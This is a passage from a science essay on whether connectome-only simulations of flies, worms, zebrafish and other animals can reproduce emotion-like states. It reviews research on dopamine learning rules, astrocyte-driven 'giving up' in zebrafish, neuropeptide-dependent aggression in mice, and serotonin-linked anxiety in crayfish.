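Here $k_i$ is 1 if the Kenyon cell is active and 0 otherwise, $d$ is 1 if dopamine is present and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the fraction of its strength that the synapse loses in one pairing. If $\eta$ is 0.5, odor A now gives the approach neuron 50 units and the avoidance neuron 100, and the fly turns away.

Odor B also activates 100 Kenyon cells, ten of which respond to odor A as well. It gives the approach neuron $90 + 10 \times 0.5 = 95$ units, so the fly's response to odor B hardly changes. A shock without an odor changes nothing because no Kenyon cells are active. An odor without dopamine also changes nothing.

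In a model with the Shiu equations, the same shock would only make the dopamine neuron fire and briefly excite the cells it synapses onto. The next time odor A arrived, both output neurons would again receive 100 units, and the simulated fly would respond as it did before the shock. If the dopamine neuron had synapses onto the approach neuron, the shock would even excite the cell that draws the fly towards the odor.

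Letting the synapses change would help only if the modeler chose the right rule. With the same wiring but a plus sign in place of the minus sign, odor A would give the approach neuron 150 units, and the fly would seek out the odor that came with the shock.

### What the one-line rule leaves out

The fly's actual rule is more complicated. According to *Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons*, an enzyme called Rutabaga in the Kenyon cells detects when the signals for odor and punishment coincide, and then makes cyclic AMP. The connectome doesn't show how much of this enzyme a synapse has or how long the cyclic AMP lasts.

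A single value of $\eta$ for a whole compartment would also be too simple. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* reports that pairing with dopamine increased the calcium signals in some boutons (the swellings along an axon that release transmitter) and reduced them in others, even on the same axon, depending on how strongly each had responded before. *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific* reports that synapses change in this way only if they are enriched in the enzyme CaMKII and the fly has slept at night.

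The fly can also learn from an odor without any shock. In *Prior experience conditionally inhibits the expression of new learning in Drosophila*, repeated exposure to an odor made certain dopamine neurons respond to it more strongly. Two types of output neuron then responded less, and flies came to avoid the odor. A model that switched dopamine on only for punishments would not reproduce this kind of learning.

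Receptors add more uncertainty. *A pair of dopaminergic neurons DAN-c1 mediate Drosophila larval aversive olfactory learning* found that aversive odor learning in fly larvae depends on a particular family of dopamine receptors. Muralidhara and Hardege note that insects also have ion channels that dopamine opens directly. Modeling dopamine as a fast transmitter may therefore be accurate for some of its effects, but it does not capture lasting changes in synapses.

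Modelers can still infer a good deal about learning from the wiring. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* reports that about 8% of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input, much more than biologists had expected. *New genetic tools for mushroom body output neurons in Drosophila* describes output neurons that connect back to the dopamine neurons. In some models, such feedback makes learning level off once the fly expects the punishment. When Liu mixed the connections of the reward and punishment dopamine neurons in a model, it stored fewer odor memories regardless of its other settings.

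Learned avoidance of a shock is the sort of behavior people cite as evidence of affect, since the fly seems to treat the odor as a sign of something bad. A simulation with fixed synapses can't provide this evidence because it can't learn to avoid anything. Minnick's and Asis's models did learn, because their builders wrote rules for changing the synapses. An accurate copy of the fly's rule would belong in any emulation, but the avoidance is poor evidence that the copy is accurate, since the one-line formula above is enough to produce it.

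A modeler of the fly can attach a learning rule to dopamine neurons and compartments already in the connectome, but a modeler of the worm would also have to add nearly all the serotonin links.

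## Glia and giving up in the zebrafish

Neuromodulators act on glia as well as on neurons. The glia best known for signaling are astrocytes, whose fine branches wrap around synapses. One human astrocyte can reach as many as two million synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026). In young zebrafish, astrocytes help cause what researchers call giving up, in which a fish stops swimming after its efforts have failed. If giving up resembles a mood, connectome-only models omit some of the cells that a mood-like state depends on.

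### Slow signals in cells that don't spike

Astrocytes respond to chemicals with a rise in calcium inside the cell. In 1989 Steve Finkbeiner, a graduate student in Stephen Smith's laboratory at Yale, added the transmitter glutamate to a dish of brain cells and saw waves of calcium pass from one astrocyte to the next. Quanta Magazine reports that such waves take seconds to minutes to spread, whereas neurons signal in milliseconds.

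Astrocytes also produce small calcium signals close to the membrane. *TrpML-mediated astrocyte microdomain Ca2+ transients regulate astrocyte–tracheal interactions* explains that neuromodulators mainly drive the larger signals that fill the whole cell. In vertebrates, the main trigger of these larger signals seems to be noradrenaline (norepinephrine), a monoamine that neurons release when something startles or arouses the animal. Wahis and Holt (2021), in *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*, point out that most research on noradrenaline assumed it acts directly on neurons, although astrocytes respond to it too.

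The electron microscope images behind a connectome show glia, but the connectivity matrix built from them has rows and columns only for neurons, so it omits even the synapses that neurons make onto glia. The usual model neuron doesn't suit glia either, because it communicates only by spiking, and the glia that Minnick and colleagues treated as neurons almost never spiked. A fuller map could list the synapses that each astrocyte surrounds, but it wouldn't show what makes the astrocyte's calcium rise or what the cell then releases.

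### When swimming stops working

A zebrafish larva tries to hold its position in flowing water. If the pattern on the floor of its tank drifts forward, the larva swims forward to keep up. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019), Mu, Bennett and colleagues put paralyzed larvae in a virtual world and detected their attempts to swim from electrical signals in the tail. At first, each attempt moved the pattern backward, as if the fish had advanced. Then the team cut this link, so the attempts had no effect. The fish tried harder to swim, typically gave up after about 20 seconds, and tried again a little later.

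The team imaged neurons and astrocytes across the brain while this happened. A cluster of noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain fired when swimming failed. The noradrenaline raised calcium in radial astrocytes, the fish's counterpart of mammalian astrocytes, and the calcium built up as failed attempts continued. The astrocytes then activated L-MO, a group of inhibitory neurons that suppress swimming.

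A simple formula shows how such a buildup could work. Let $c$ be the calcium level, let each failed swim add one unit, and let $r$ be the number of failed swims per second:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = r - \frac{c}{\tau}, \qquad c(t) = r\tau\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Suppose that $\tau$ is 30 seconds and the fish stops when $c$ reaches 15 (both numbers are invented). A fish that fails once a second stops after about 21 seconds. A fish that fails once every three seconds never stops, because its calcium levels off at 10. The formula has the same form as that of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but the time constant here is 1,500 times the 20 milliseconds in the Shiu model.

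To test whether the astrocytes caused the change, the team disabled some of them with a laser. In the paper, passivity fell by about half, though Quanta Magazine says these fish never stopped swimming. Either the remaining astrocytes could still stop the fish some of the time, or another pathway also contributes to passivity. When the team activated the astrocytes artificially, fish stopped at once. Janelia, where the team worked, reported that fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time passive, while normal fish rarely paused.

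### From noradrenaline to adenosine

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced how astrocytes quiet the swimming circuit, which the 2019 experiments hadn't shown. They first found that the noradrenaline neurons drive both the early struggle and the later passivity. These two phases use different receptors, so the team could block one phase and leave the other largely intact.

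| What the team did | Early struggle | Later passivity |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked α1 receptors, which noradrenaline needs to raise astrocyte calcium | Unchanged | Reduced |
| Blocked β receptors | Much weaker | Reduced in some fish, but not overall |
| Released extra ATP | Unchanged | Began sooner |
| Blocked adenosine receptors with caffeine | Unchanged | Reduced |

Cells use ATP for energy, but they can also release it as a signal. A fluorescent sensor showed ATP rising outside the cells during futile swimming. The sensor could not show whether the ATP came from astrocytes or neurons, but other evidence suggested astrocytes. ATP rose after astrocyte calcium did. It also rose when the team activated astrocytes while a drug kept the neurons silent. When the team gave only astrocytes a pump that removes calcium, less ATP appeared and the fish stayed passive for less time.

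Enzymes on the outside of cells turn ATP into adenosine. Blocking one of these enzymes reduced passivity, but blocking the receptors for ATP itself did not. The adenosine seems to act through a receptor called A2B, whose gene is active in neurons near L-MO. Caffeine made L-MO's response to a failed struggle smaller and shorter.

Some of these steps are more certain than others. Drugs in the water reach the whole fish, and caffeine does more than block adenosine receptors. Chen and colleagues also activated astrocytes over large areas of the brain, so L-MO may not be the only target. But the calcium pump acted only in astrocytes, and its results agree with those of the drugs.

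In circuits of neurons, a signal often similarly excites a target and then, a few milliseconds later, inhibits it by a second route. In the zebrafish, the second route runs through astrocytes and takes seconds. A connectome-only model of the fish would include the L-MO neurons and the noradrenaline neurons, which also release glutamate. It could therefore reproduce some of the early excitation, but it would lack the main known route to the inhibition that follows. The simulated fish would probably keep struggling for much longer than a real one.

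### What ketamine changes

Ketamine is an anesthetic that at lower doses can relieve depression within hours, much faster than most antidepressants. In *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*, Duque, Chen and colleagues (2025) briefly gave it to zebrafish larvae, washed it out and tested the fish in the virtual world. The treated fish swam normally when swimming worked, but when it didn't, they spent less time passive than untreated fish. The difference was still there a day later.

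During the exposure, ketamine raised noradrenaline in the hindbrain and kept astrocyte calcium high for more than 20 minutes. Blocking the α1 receptors prevented both the calcium rise and the later persistence. Activating either the noradrenaline neurons or the astrocytes for half an hour reproduced the later effect without ketamine. So the same cells make a fish give up when they are briefly active, but make it less likely to give up after a long period of strong activity.

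The likely reason is that the circuit becomes less sensitive. An hour after ketamine, astrocytes responded less to failed swims of similar vigor. They also responded less when the team activated the noradrenaline neurons directly with light, so weaker firing in those neurons cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody knows which molecules change. Duque and colleagues suggest the change may be in receptors, in which case connectomes made before and after treatment could look the same.

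The study also compared fish with mice. In mice hanging by the tail, a standard test of antidepressants, astrocyte calcium in one part of the cortex rose as they struggled and peaked when they went still. These recordings show only a correlation, and they come from a region that may have no role in stopping. Two days of a stress hormone made fish more passive when swimming failed, and ketamine reversed the effect. Long treatment with stress hormones also makes mice more passive. A single dose of common antidepressants had no effect on the fish, and these drugs work slowly in people too. Bompey reports in *Ketamine Reduces “Giving Up” by Targeting Brain Support Cells* that Misha Ahrens, who led the fish research, warned against taking the results "too literally".

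### Helplessness or control of effort

Some descriptions of these experiments assume that the fish's passivity is emotional. Quanta Magazine writes of a change from hope to hopelessness, and Janelia described its passive fish as "languishing in defeat". The comparison with mood has some support. The passive state lasts much longer than a reflex, and it follows more than one kind of failure. Chen and colleagues found that fish under ultraviolet light they could not escape also struggled and then went still. Stress hormones and ketamine also affect the state as they affect passivity in mice.

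A fish that stops swimming when swimming achieves nothing saves energy, which would be sensible even for an animal without feelings. The fish resumes within a minute or so, which looks more like a pause between attempts than like despair. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that low oxygen also affects the noradrenaline neurons involved in giving up and the glia that respond to them, and that activating these neurons for a minute changes swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. A system that matches effort to what the body can sustain would explain both the giving up and the response to low oxygen.

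The two readings can both be true, since in people fatigue and discouragement limit effort and also feel bad. But the fish experiments haven't shown that failure is bad for the fish beyond its effect on swimming. In mice, by comparison, stress hormones reduce the preference for sugar water, which has nothing to do with struggling. If zebrafish lost interest in food after futile swimming, the case for affect would be stronger.

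A harsher experiment comes closer to what psychologists call helplessness. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* reports that zebrafish about a week older than most larvae in such studies become immobile after inescapable shocks, and that a region called the ventral habenula is unusually active as they do. Duque and colleagues say that futile swimming involves mostly other regions. The role of astrocytes in the milder test therefore may not extend to the harsher one, which is more likely to involve suffering.

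### Astrocytes in mice and flies

Experiments on mice suggest that many of the effects biologists attributed to noradrenaline acting on neurons may come from its action on astrocytes. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that noradrenaline weakens certain synapses in the mouse brain even when neurons lack receptors for it. When they removed the receptors from astrocytes instead, or silenced the astrocytes by any of three other methods, noradrenaline no longer affected the synapses. The last steps again involved ATP and adenosine.

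Insects use octopamine and tyramine much as vertebrates use noradrenaline. *Neuromodulators signal through astrocytes to alter neural circuit activity and behaviour* (Ma, Stork and colleagues, 2016) showed that in fly larvae these two chemicals activate a receptor on astrocytes, and that calcium then enters the astrocytes through a channel called Water witch. The astrocytes then silence nearby dopamine neurons, apparently through adenosine receptors. Removing either the octopamine-tyramine receptor or Water witch only from astrocytes stopped the two chemicals from silencing the dopamine neurons. It also changed how larvae followed odors and reacted to a startling touch.

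This is strong evidence by the standard that *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* proposes. The standard combines recordings of astrocyte calcium in behaving animals, the removal of a signaling component from astrocytes only, and a resulting change in the circuit or the behavior. The review also notes that the step between calcium and adenosine in the fly is still uncertain. The Shiu model counts octopamine as excitatory, but here octopamine silences dopamine neurons. It does so through astrocytes, which the model doesn't contain.

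Octopamine and tyramine may also control which other transmitters an astrocyte responds to. Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) call this control a gate in *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*. Guttenplan told Quanta Magazine that the astrocytes in a dissected fly brain responded to no other transmitter until the team added the fly's versions of noradrenaline, and then responded to all of them. But *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila* reports that some astrocytes in living flies responded to glutamate, acetylcholine or ATP applied alone, so the gate may not be fully closed in every astrocyte.

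Fly glia also affect neurons by controlling how long chemicals remain outside the cells. In *Astrocyte Ca2+ Influx Negatively Regulates Neuronal Activity*, a sudden rise in astrocyte calcium quickly paralyzed the flies. The astrocytes also lost some of the transporters that take up GABA, which would leave more of this inhibitory transmitter around the neurons. Another group of glia contains an enzyme that breaks down tyramine, and flies with less of the enzyme make shorter flights, according to *Biogenic Amines and Neuromodulation of Animal Behavior*.

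The zebrafish work does not show whether insects depend on glia for anything like giving up. The experiments in fly larvae concern smell and startle, and the connectomes that people now run as simulations come from adults. The chemistry is similar across species, but its effects differ, so a modeler could not safely copy the zebrafish rule into a fly model. Adenosine seems to excite the neurons that stop a zebrafish from swimming, while in fly larvae it inhibits dopamine neurons and in mice it weakens synapses.

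### The worm's few glia

The worm has only 56 glia for its 302 neurons. In *Behaviorally consequential astrocytic regulation of neural circuits*, Nagai, Yu and colleagues compare 16 functions of astrocytes in worms, flies, zebrafish, mice and people, and count separately the functions that other glia perform. Their comparison is a good reason not to treat glia as one missing part that is the same in every animal.

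Even so, some worm glia do more than support neurons. Two of them, the amphid sheath glia, surround the endings of sensory neurons in the head. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Sensory Glia Detect Repulsive Odorants and Drive Olfactory Adaptation* that these glia respond to unpleasant odors themselves, without needing signals from the neurons. They then release GABA, which inhibits ASH, the neuron that becomes more sensitive to harm after a tap on the dish. This helps the worm stop reacting to a persistent odor. A simulated worm without these two cells might keep avoiding the odor for too long, and an observer could mistake the missing adaptation for a stronger dislike.

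## Fear-like and aggressive states when the chemistry is blocked

If an emotion-like state depends on chemistry that a connectome omits, blocking that chemistry in a living animal should weaken or end the state, even though the wiring stays the same. Experimenters have tried this in mice, worms, crayfish and bumblebees.

Animals cannot describe how they feel, so researchers need other signs of emotion to compare them. In 2014 David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs of Caltech proposed four features that emotion-like states share across species. Such a state persists after the event that caused it, and it scales, so a stronger event produces a stronger state. It has valence, a good or bad character. It also generalizes, meaning that different events can cause it and that it changes how the animal responds to other things. For example, *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* reports that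 strong puffs of air make flies more active for about ten minutes and easier to startle. Evidence of scaling comes from *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, which reports that flies' movements in an open arena change more the longer they spend alone, go without mating or undergo mechanical shocks.

A state can have all four features without any feeling. *Animal emotion*, a review of such definitions, points out that Anderson and Adolphs put the word "subjective" in brackets when they listed what an emotion produces, because they did not expect every animal to have subjective experience. A programmer could write all four features into a simulated fly in a few lines of code, using a number that rises after each blow, falls slowly and makes the fly avoid everything while the number is high. The features are useful for finding out whether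 chemistry matters to emotion-like behavior, but they are much weaker evidence of feeling.

### A lasting aggressive state in mice

The ventromedial hypothalamus, a region deep in the mouse brain, contains neurons that control attacks on intruders. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* found a pattern in their combined activity that differs between the milder and fiercer phases of an encounter, even when the mouse is not interacting with the intruder. The pattern therefore seems to represent how aggressive the mouse is, not just what it is doing.

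This activity behaves like a line attractor, which Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* compares to a valley. Activity on the slopes soon runs down to the valley floor, but the floor is almost level, so activity there moves only slowly. A simple version needs two equations:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -\frac{x_1}{\tau_1} + u(t), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -\frac{x_2}{\tau_2}$$

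Here $x_1$ is the position along the floor, $x_2$ is the distance up the side, and $u(t)$ is the push from each new provocation. Suppose $\tau_1$ is 100 seconds and $\tau_2$ is one second (both numbers are invented). Ten seconds after a disturbance, 90% of the change in $x_1$ remains, while the change in $x_2$ is almost gone. Three pushes of one unit, ten seconds apart, bring $x_1$ to about 2.7, so the position along the floor both persists and scales with repeated provocation.

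Neurons that excite one another could produce the slow decay, and so could a slow signal. As with the worm's dwelling, a loop of fast synapses would need almost perfect tuning. If the loop held activity for 100 seconds, weakening it by 1% would cut that time to two seconds. If a chemical made the input fade over ten seconds instead of 20 milliseconds, a loop strength $w$ of 0.9 would be enough to hold activity for 100 seconds, and weakening the loop by 1% would still leave 92 seconds. Slow chemistry can therefore make a lasting state much easier to build, even in a circuit that also uses loops.

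In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024), Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues tested whether this circuit needs such chemistry. They used CRISPR gene editing to disable the receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin in one type of neuron in the ventromedial hypothalamus. They edited the neurons in adult mice, so abnormal development cannot explain the results. They then recorded single neurons while the mice met intruders.

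The edited mice attacked less. Their neurons stayed active for less time, and the line attractor was gone. But the neurons' overall activity fell only slightly, and they still responded differently to males and females and to different behaviors, so the editing probably had not badly damaged them. According to Caltech, the mice still fought, but with less vigor. So the mice could still be aggressive without the attractor, but they mostly lost the ability to sustain and escalate their aggression.

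The experiment disabled both receptors at once, so it does not show which of the two peptides matters more. Nair (2025), in *The neural computation of internal affective states*, reports that both peptides produce persistent responses in these neurons when supplied to tissue outside the body.

Connections between the neurons also seem to matter. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Caltech researchers used lasers to activate chosen neurons in mice. When they activated neurons that contribute to the attractor, the effects of successive pulses added up and the activity persisted. When they activated other neurons, the activity quickly returned to the attractor. Activating one attractor neuron also excited others, at an average distance of about 0.14 millimeters in the eight mice that Nair describes. Mice with stronger links between these neurons had more stable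 attractors.

As in the worm, a peptide could carry part of one neuron's effect on another, so these links don't prove that synapses alone sustain the state. In the researchers' simulations, dense connections combined with slow transmission best matched the recordings. A connectome of the region would show the connections but not the slow transmission.

### Worms that flee for longer without peptides

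An experiment on worms had nearly the opposite result. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) put worms on a small patch of food between two copper plates and passed an alternating current through the agar. At 30 volts, the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimeters a second to between 0.2 and 0.3, and they left the food. After a five-second shock, they stayed fast for a minute and a half. At 75 volts, most slowed down during the shock and sped up when it stopped. After a 45-second shock at that voltage, they stayed fast for more than two minutes.

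The worms sped up when shocked even on a plate covered with bacteria, so they were not just reacting to leaving their food. Heat did not explain the response either, since a five-second shock did not measurably warm the agar and worms with impaired temperature sensing still responded. The response faded during a continuous ten-minute shock, but probably not from fatigue, because worms given five short shocks with rests in between stayed fast for much longer.

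Tee and colleagues suggest that the response may reflect something like fear. Their evidence that it persists is good, but the other features are less certain. The stronger shock generally had a longer effect, which they take as evidence of scaling, but a minute at 75 volts did not increase the worms' speed. They infer that the state is negative because the worms ignored food, which normally slows them down. However, a strong shock might simply interfere with a worm's response to food. That would also weaken their case for generalization, which relies mainly on the same observation.

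The experiment also included two strains with mutations in *egl-3*, the gene for an enzyme needed to make many neuropeptides, with about 30 worms in each group. Both strains sped up less than normal worms during the 30-volt shock but stayed fast for much longer afterwards. They also stayed fast for longer after 75 volts. Strains with impaired production of dopamine, serotonin, tyramine or octopamine responded much like normal worms.

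The simplest version of the claim about chemistry predicts that blocking peptides will shorten a fear-like state. In these worms, some peptides seem to strengthen the initial response and others to end it, but the worms kept fleeing without them. Other chemistry could still sustain the fleeing, because the mutations do not affect insulin-like peptides. The mutants also lacked normal peptides all their lives, so their nervous systems may have developed differently.

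A fear-like state in a worm may also have several parts. *Deconstructing a behavioral state* (Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of unpleasant experiences add up over several minutes. Some of the neurons that track these experiences affect the worm's speed, while others affect how strongly it reacts to the next unpleasant stimulus. These neurons work in parallel and stay active through different mechanisms. Blocking one chemical could therefore remove one part of the state and leave the rest.

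### Serotonin and an anti-anxiety drug in crayfish

Crayfish prefer dark places but also explore well-lit ones. Fossat, Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues (2014), in *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin*, put them in an underwater maze with two dark arms and two lit ones for ten minutes at a time. The 55 unstressed crayfish spent 36% of their time in the lit arms. Crayfish that had just received half an hour of repeated electric shocks hardly entered the lit arms, and often stopped at the entrance and turned back. They avoided the light for at least 30 minutes afterwards but behaved normally by 90 minutes. The maze was new to them and delivered no shocks, so the avoidance was more than a reaction to the shock itself.

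The shocks raised serotonin in the brain. Injecting serotonin made unstressed crayfish avoid the light too, and giving crayfish a mixture of two serotonin blockers before the shocks prevented the avoidance. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug that treats anxiety in people, largely abolished the avoidance even when Fossat and colleagues gave it after the shocks. The drug did not change how much time unstressed crayfish spent in the lit arms or how well they moved, so it probably did not work by making the animals generally more active.

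The group's follow-up study, *Serotonin but not dopamine controls the stress response*, measured behavior and brain chemistry. The table shows average results.

| Treatment | Time in the lit arms | Brain serotonin (picograms per milligram) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 277 |
| Strong shocks for 30 minutes | 8% | 451 |
| Strong shocks and chlordiazepoxide | 24% | 384 |
| Injection of salt water | 37% | Not given |
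| Injection of serotonin | 7% | 1,350 |
| Injection of dopamine | 36% | Not given |

The dopamine injection is a helpful control because it raised brain dopamine from about 82 to 1,750 picograms per milligram without making the crayfish avoid light. A large dose of just any monoamine is therefore not enough to cause the avoidance. However, the serotonin injection raised brain serotonin to about three times the level in shocked crayfish, so its effects may differ from those of the natural rise.

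The results for chlordiazepoxide are harder to reconcile with the idea that serotonin is the anxiety-like state. Treated crayfish spent much more time in the light, although their serotonin was not significantly lower than in other shocked crayfish. High serotonin is therefore not sufficient for the avoidance. The drug acts at a later step, on receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Fast inhibition is one of the few things a connectome-only model includes, at least roughly. A modeler could imitate the drug by strengthening inhibitory synapses, but the model would first need an anxiety-like state for the drug to suppress.

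The avoidance has most of the four features. It outlasts the shocks, and it grew as the researchers increased the current from 4 to 10 milliamperes. It also has more than one cause. *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish* reports that crayfish avoided the light after losing a fight, that they avoided it more when the winner attacked them more after their defeat, and that chlordiazepoxide suppressed the avoidance. The behavior also makes it plausible that the underlying state is negative.

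The evidence about serotonin from other crustaceans is mixed. Adding it increased anxiety-like behavior in the larvae of a swimming crab, according to *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin*. But Hamilton, Kwan and colleagues (2016) found that a high dose of fluoxetine (Prozac) reduced such behavior in shore crabs (*Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness*). Fluoxetine slows the removal of serotonin from around neurons, so one might have expected it to increase the behavior. The effect of serotonin may depend on the species, the dose or which receptors it reaches.

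### Bumblebees and an unexpected sip of sugar

*Do Insects Have Emotions?* describes a 2016 study by Perry and colleagues of what may be a good state in bumblebees. The researchers trained bees with blue and green artificial flowers on opposite sides of an arena. One color came with a 30% sugar solution and the other with plain water. They then offered three new flowers with positions and colors in between. Bees that had just received an unexpected sip of sugar solution were more inclined to treat these ambiguous flowers as rewarding. The researchers interpreted this as a positive emotion-like state because people in a good mood also tend to expect good things.

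In a second test, the sip made bees return to foraging sooner after a simulated predator attack. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors abolished both effects. The sip's effect on two different responses is some evidence of generalization.

*Do Insects Have Emotions?* raises the simpler possibility that sugar increases a bee's motivation to look for food. This would explain the flower result, and probably the predator result too, since a hungrier bee has more reason to resume foraging. The dopamine blocker does not distinguish between the two explanations, because dopamine could be involved in appetite as well as mood. A better test would measure a choice unrelated to food.

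### Loops in the fly's aggression circuits

Simulations of the fly's compass keep a direction in the dark, which is good evidence that wiring can sustain a pattern of activity without a slow chemical signal. If emotion-like states work the same way, a connectome-only model might sustain them too. Biologists can test this directly in flies, because activating a few known neurons makes the flies aggressive.

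In males, activating 8 to 10 neurons of a type called P1 is enough to promote fighting. *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression* (Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues, 2015) found that the effect could last for minutes. Jung and colleagues (2020) reported that P1 neurons do not stay active that long, but that a second type, pCd, does. Males are more aggressive for a while after briefly meeting a female, and interrupting pCd activity removed this effect. Activating pCd alone did not start courtship or fighting.

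These experiments support the view that continuing activity in neurons maintains the state. They do not show that synapses sustain that activity, because a peptide acting on pCd or its partners could also sustain it. Testing the role of wiring requires interfering with a particular loop.

Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025) studied persistent aggression in female flies in *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*. In the female connectome, three types of neuron, aIPg, pC1d and pC1e, connect back to one another, and aIPg neurons also connect strongly among themselves. Earlier researchers had proposed that signals circulating in this loop keep a female aggressive. One of the earlier studies, *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females*, had found that activating pC1 neurons changes several behaviors for minutes.

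Chiu's team used light to activate chosen neurons for 30 seconds while doors kept the flies apart, and opened the doors ten minutes later. The separation matters because fighting flies can keep provoking each other. Females fought after the ten-minute wait if the team had activated aIPg, or pC1d and pC1e together, but not pC1d alone. In preliminary tests, the effect had disappeared after 30 minutes.

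The loop does not seem to be responsible. When the team silenced pC1d, activating aIPg still made flies aggressive after the light went off. In recordings, activity in both aIPg and pC1d faded with time constants of 5 to 20 seconds, whichever type the team had activated. Even at the slowest rate, almost no activity would remain after ten minutes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a mechanism directly from the wiring. A modeler could choose synapse strengths that keep activity circulating in this loop for ten minutes, and the simulated fly would stay aggressive for about as long as a real one. The match would be misleading, because the real neurons were no longer active by then.

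Chiu and colleagues do not know what sustains the state. They suggest that neurons further along the pathway may sustain it, perhaps through an attractor or through neuropeptides, and note that aIPg neurons appear to make the neuropeptide sNPF. Both mechanisms could also contribute. Heintschel, Xu and Grover (2026), in *Inhibitory-modulatory coupling generates persistent activity during working memory*, studied flies that had to link two events separated in time. They attribute the activity that bridges the gap to an interaction between inhibition and modulation rather than to excitatory loops alone. Their task concerns memory, but a lasting mood might depend on a similar mechanism.

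### Starting a state and being part of it

Blocking a chemical may eliminate a state for at least three reasons. The chemical may trigger the state, which the circuit then sustains by itself. It may be a background condition, such as a steady level of a peptide that keeps neurons excitable enough for the circuit to sustain the state. Or the chemical may sustain the state itself, because its high level, or a change it has made inside cells, persists after the event that triggered the state.

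The table shows what each possibility predicts in its purest form.

| Experiment | The chemical starts the state | It is a background condition | It carries the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block it before the event | No state | No state | No state |
| Block it once the state has begun | The state continues | The state ends | The state ends |
| Block it briefly during the state | The state continues | The state ends for good | The state returns if the chemical is still present |
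| Hold it at its normal resting level | No state | The state rises and falls as usual | The state no longer follows events |

If a chemical only starts a state, a programmer simulating the wiring could set the neurons to the right pattern of activity, and the wiring would sustain the state. If the chemical is a background condition, suitable fixed settings might replace it. If it carries the state, fixed settings will not be enough, because the simulation needs a variable that rises with each threat and stays high after the neurons have gone quiet.

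Most of the blocking experiments fall in the first row, where all three predictions are the same. The edited mice had lost their peptide receptors before they met an intruder, and the crayfish received the serotonin blockers before the shocks. The dopamine blocker was presumably active in the bees both when they drank the sugar and when they chose a flower.

The mouse results still suggest that the peptides do more than start the state, since they can produce long responses in isolated tissue. Activating the attractor neurons with a laser in mice that lack the receptors could test this. If the activity persisted, the peptides would mainly be needed to start it. If it faded quickly, they would be either a background condition or a carrier. Applying a fast-acting blocker in the middle of a fight and then washing it out could help distinguish between those two roles.

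The hormonal cycle in female mice is a clearer case of a background condition. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports an attractor that seems to represent sexual arousal and appears only at certain stages of the cycle. When it is present, activity along it rises during each mating. The cycle's stages change over days, much too slowly to follow a single mating, so something else must account for the moment-to-moment changes in activity.

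The missing peptides cannot be sustaining the state in the worms that fled from a shock, because the fleeing lasted longer without them. An experimenter could look for what sustains it by silencing different neurons or blocking insulin-like peptides a few seconds after the shock. Timing alone will not always identify the cause. For example, when experimenters briefly activate a worm's serotonin neurons, the worm keeps dwelling after they stop. This could mean that the circuit sustains the state or that serotonin's effects inside other cells are slow to fade.

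Crayfish may offer the easiest decisive test of whether serotonin maintains the anxiety-like state or only starts it. Their avoidance of light lasts at least half an hour, so researchers could give the serotonin blockers after the shocks instead of before. If the crayfish then explored the lit arms, serotonin would be helping to maintain the state. If they still avoided the light, serotonin would probably have acted during the shocks, and the next place to look for what maintains the state would be the neurons it had acted on.

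## Adding the missing parts to the models

A modeler could in principle add whatever maintains a crayfish's anxiety-like state to a simulation. Most omissions come from the way biologists prepare and photograph tissue or from a modeler's wish to keep the model simple. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed attempts to simulate the brains of five species. They found that no simulation of the worm accounted for neuropeptides and that brain models in general still largely omit neuromodulation. They also say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

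### Labeling molecules as well as shapes

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells in great detail but reveal little about their molecules. In expansion microscopy, biologists embed the tissue in a gel that swells and moves the molecules apart, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were too close together. Fluorescent labels show where particular proteins are.

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) describes LICONN, a version of this method precise enough to trace neurons and find their synapses. It labels all proteins at once to make the cells visible, according to Google Research's *A new light on neural connections*, and more specific labels can then pick out one kind of molecule. ScienceBlog's *Brain Mapping Tech Reveals Neural Connections in Unprecedented Detail* reports that the labels distinguish excitatory from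 inhibitory synapses and show gap junctions. With a fly map made this way, modelers could use measurements instead of guesses for which synapses are excitatory or inhibitory and where the gap junctions are.

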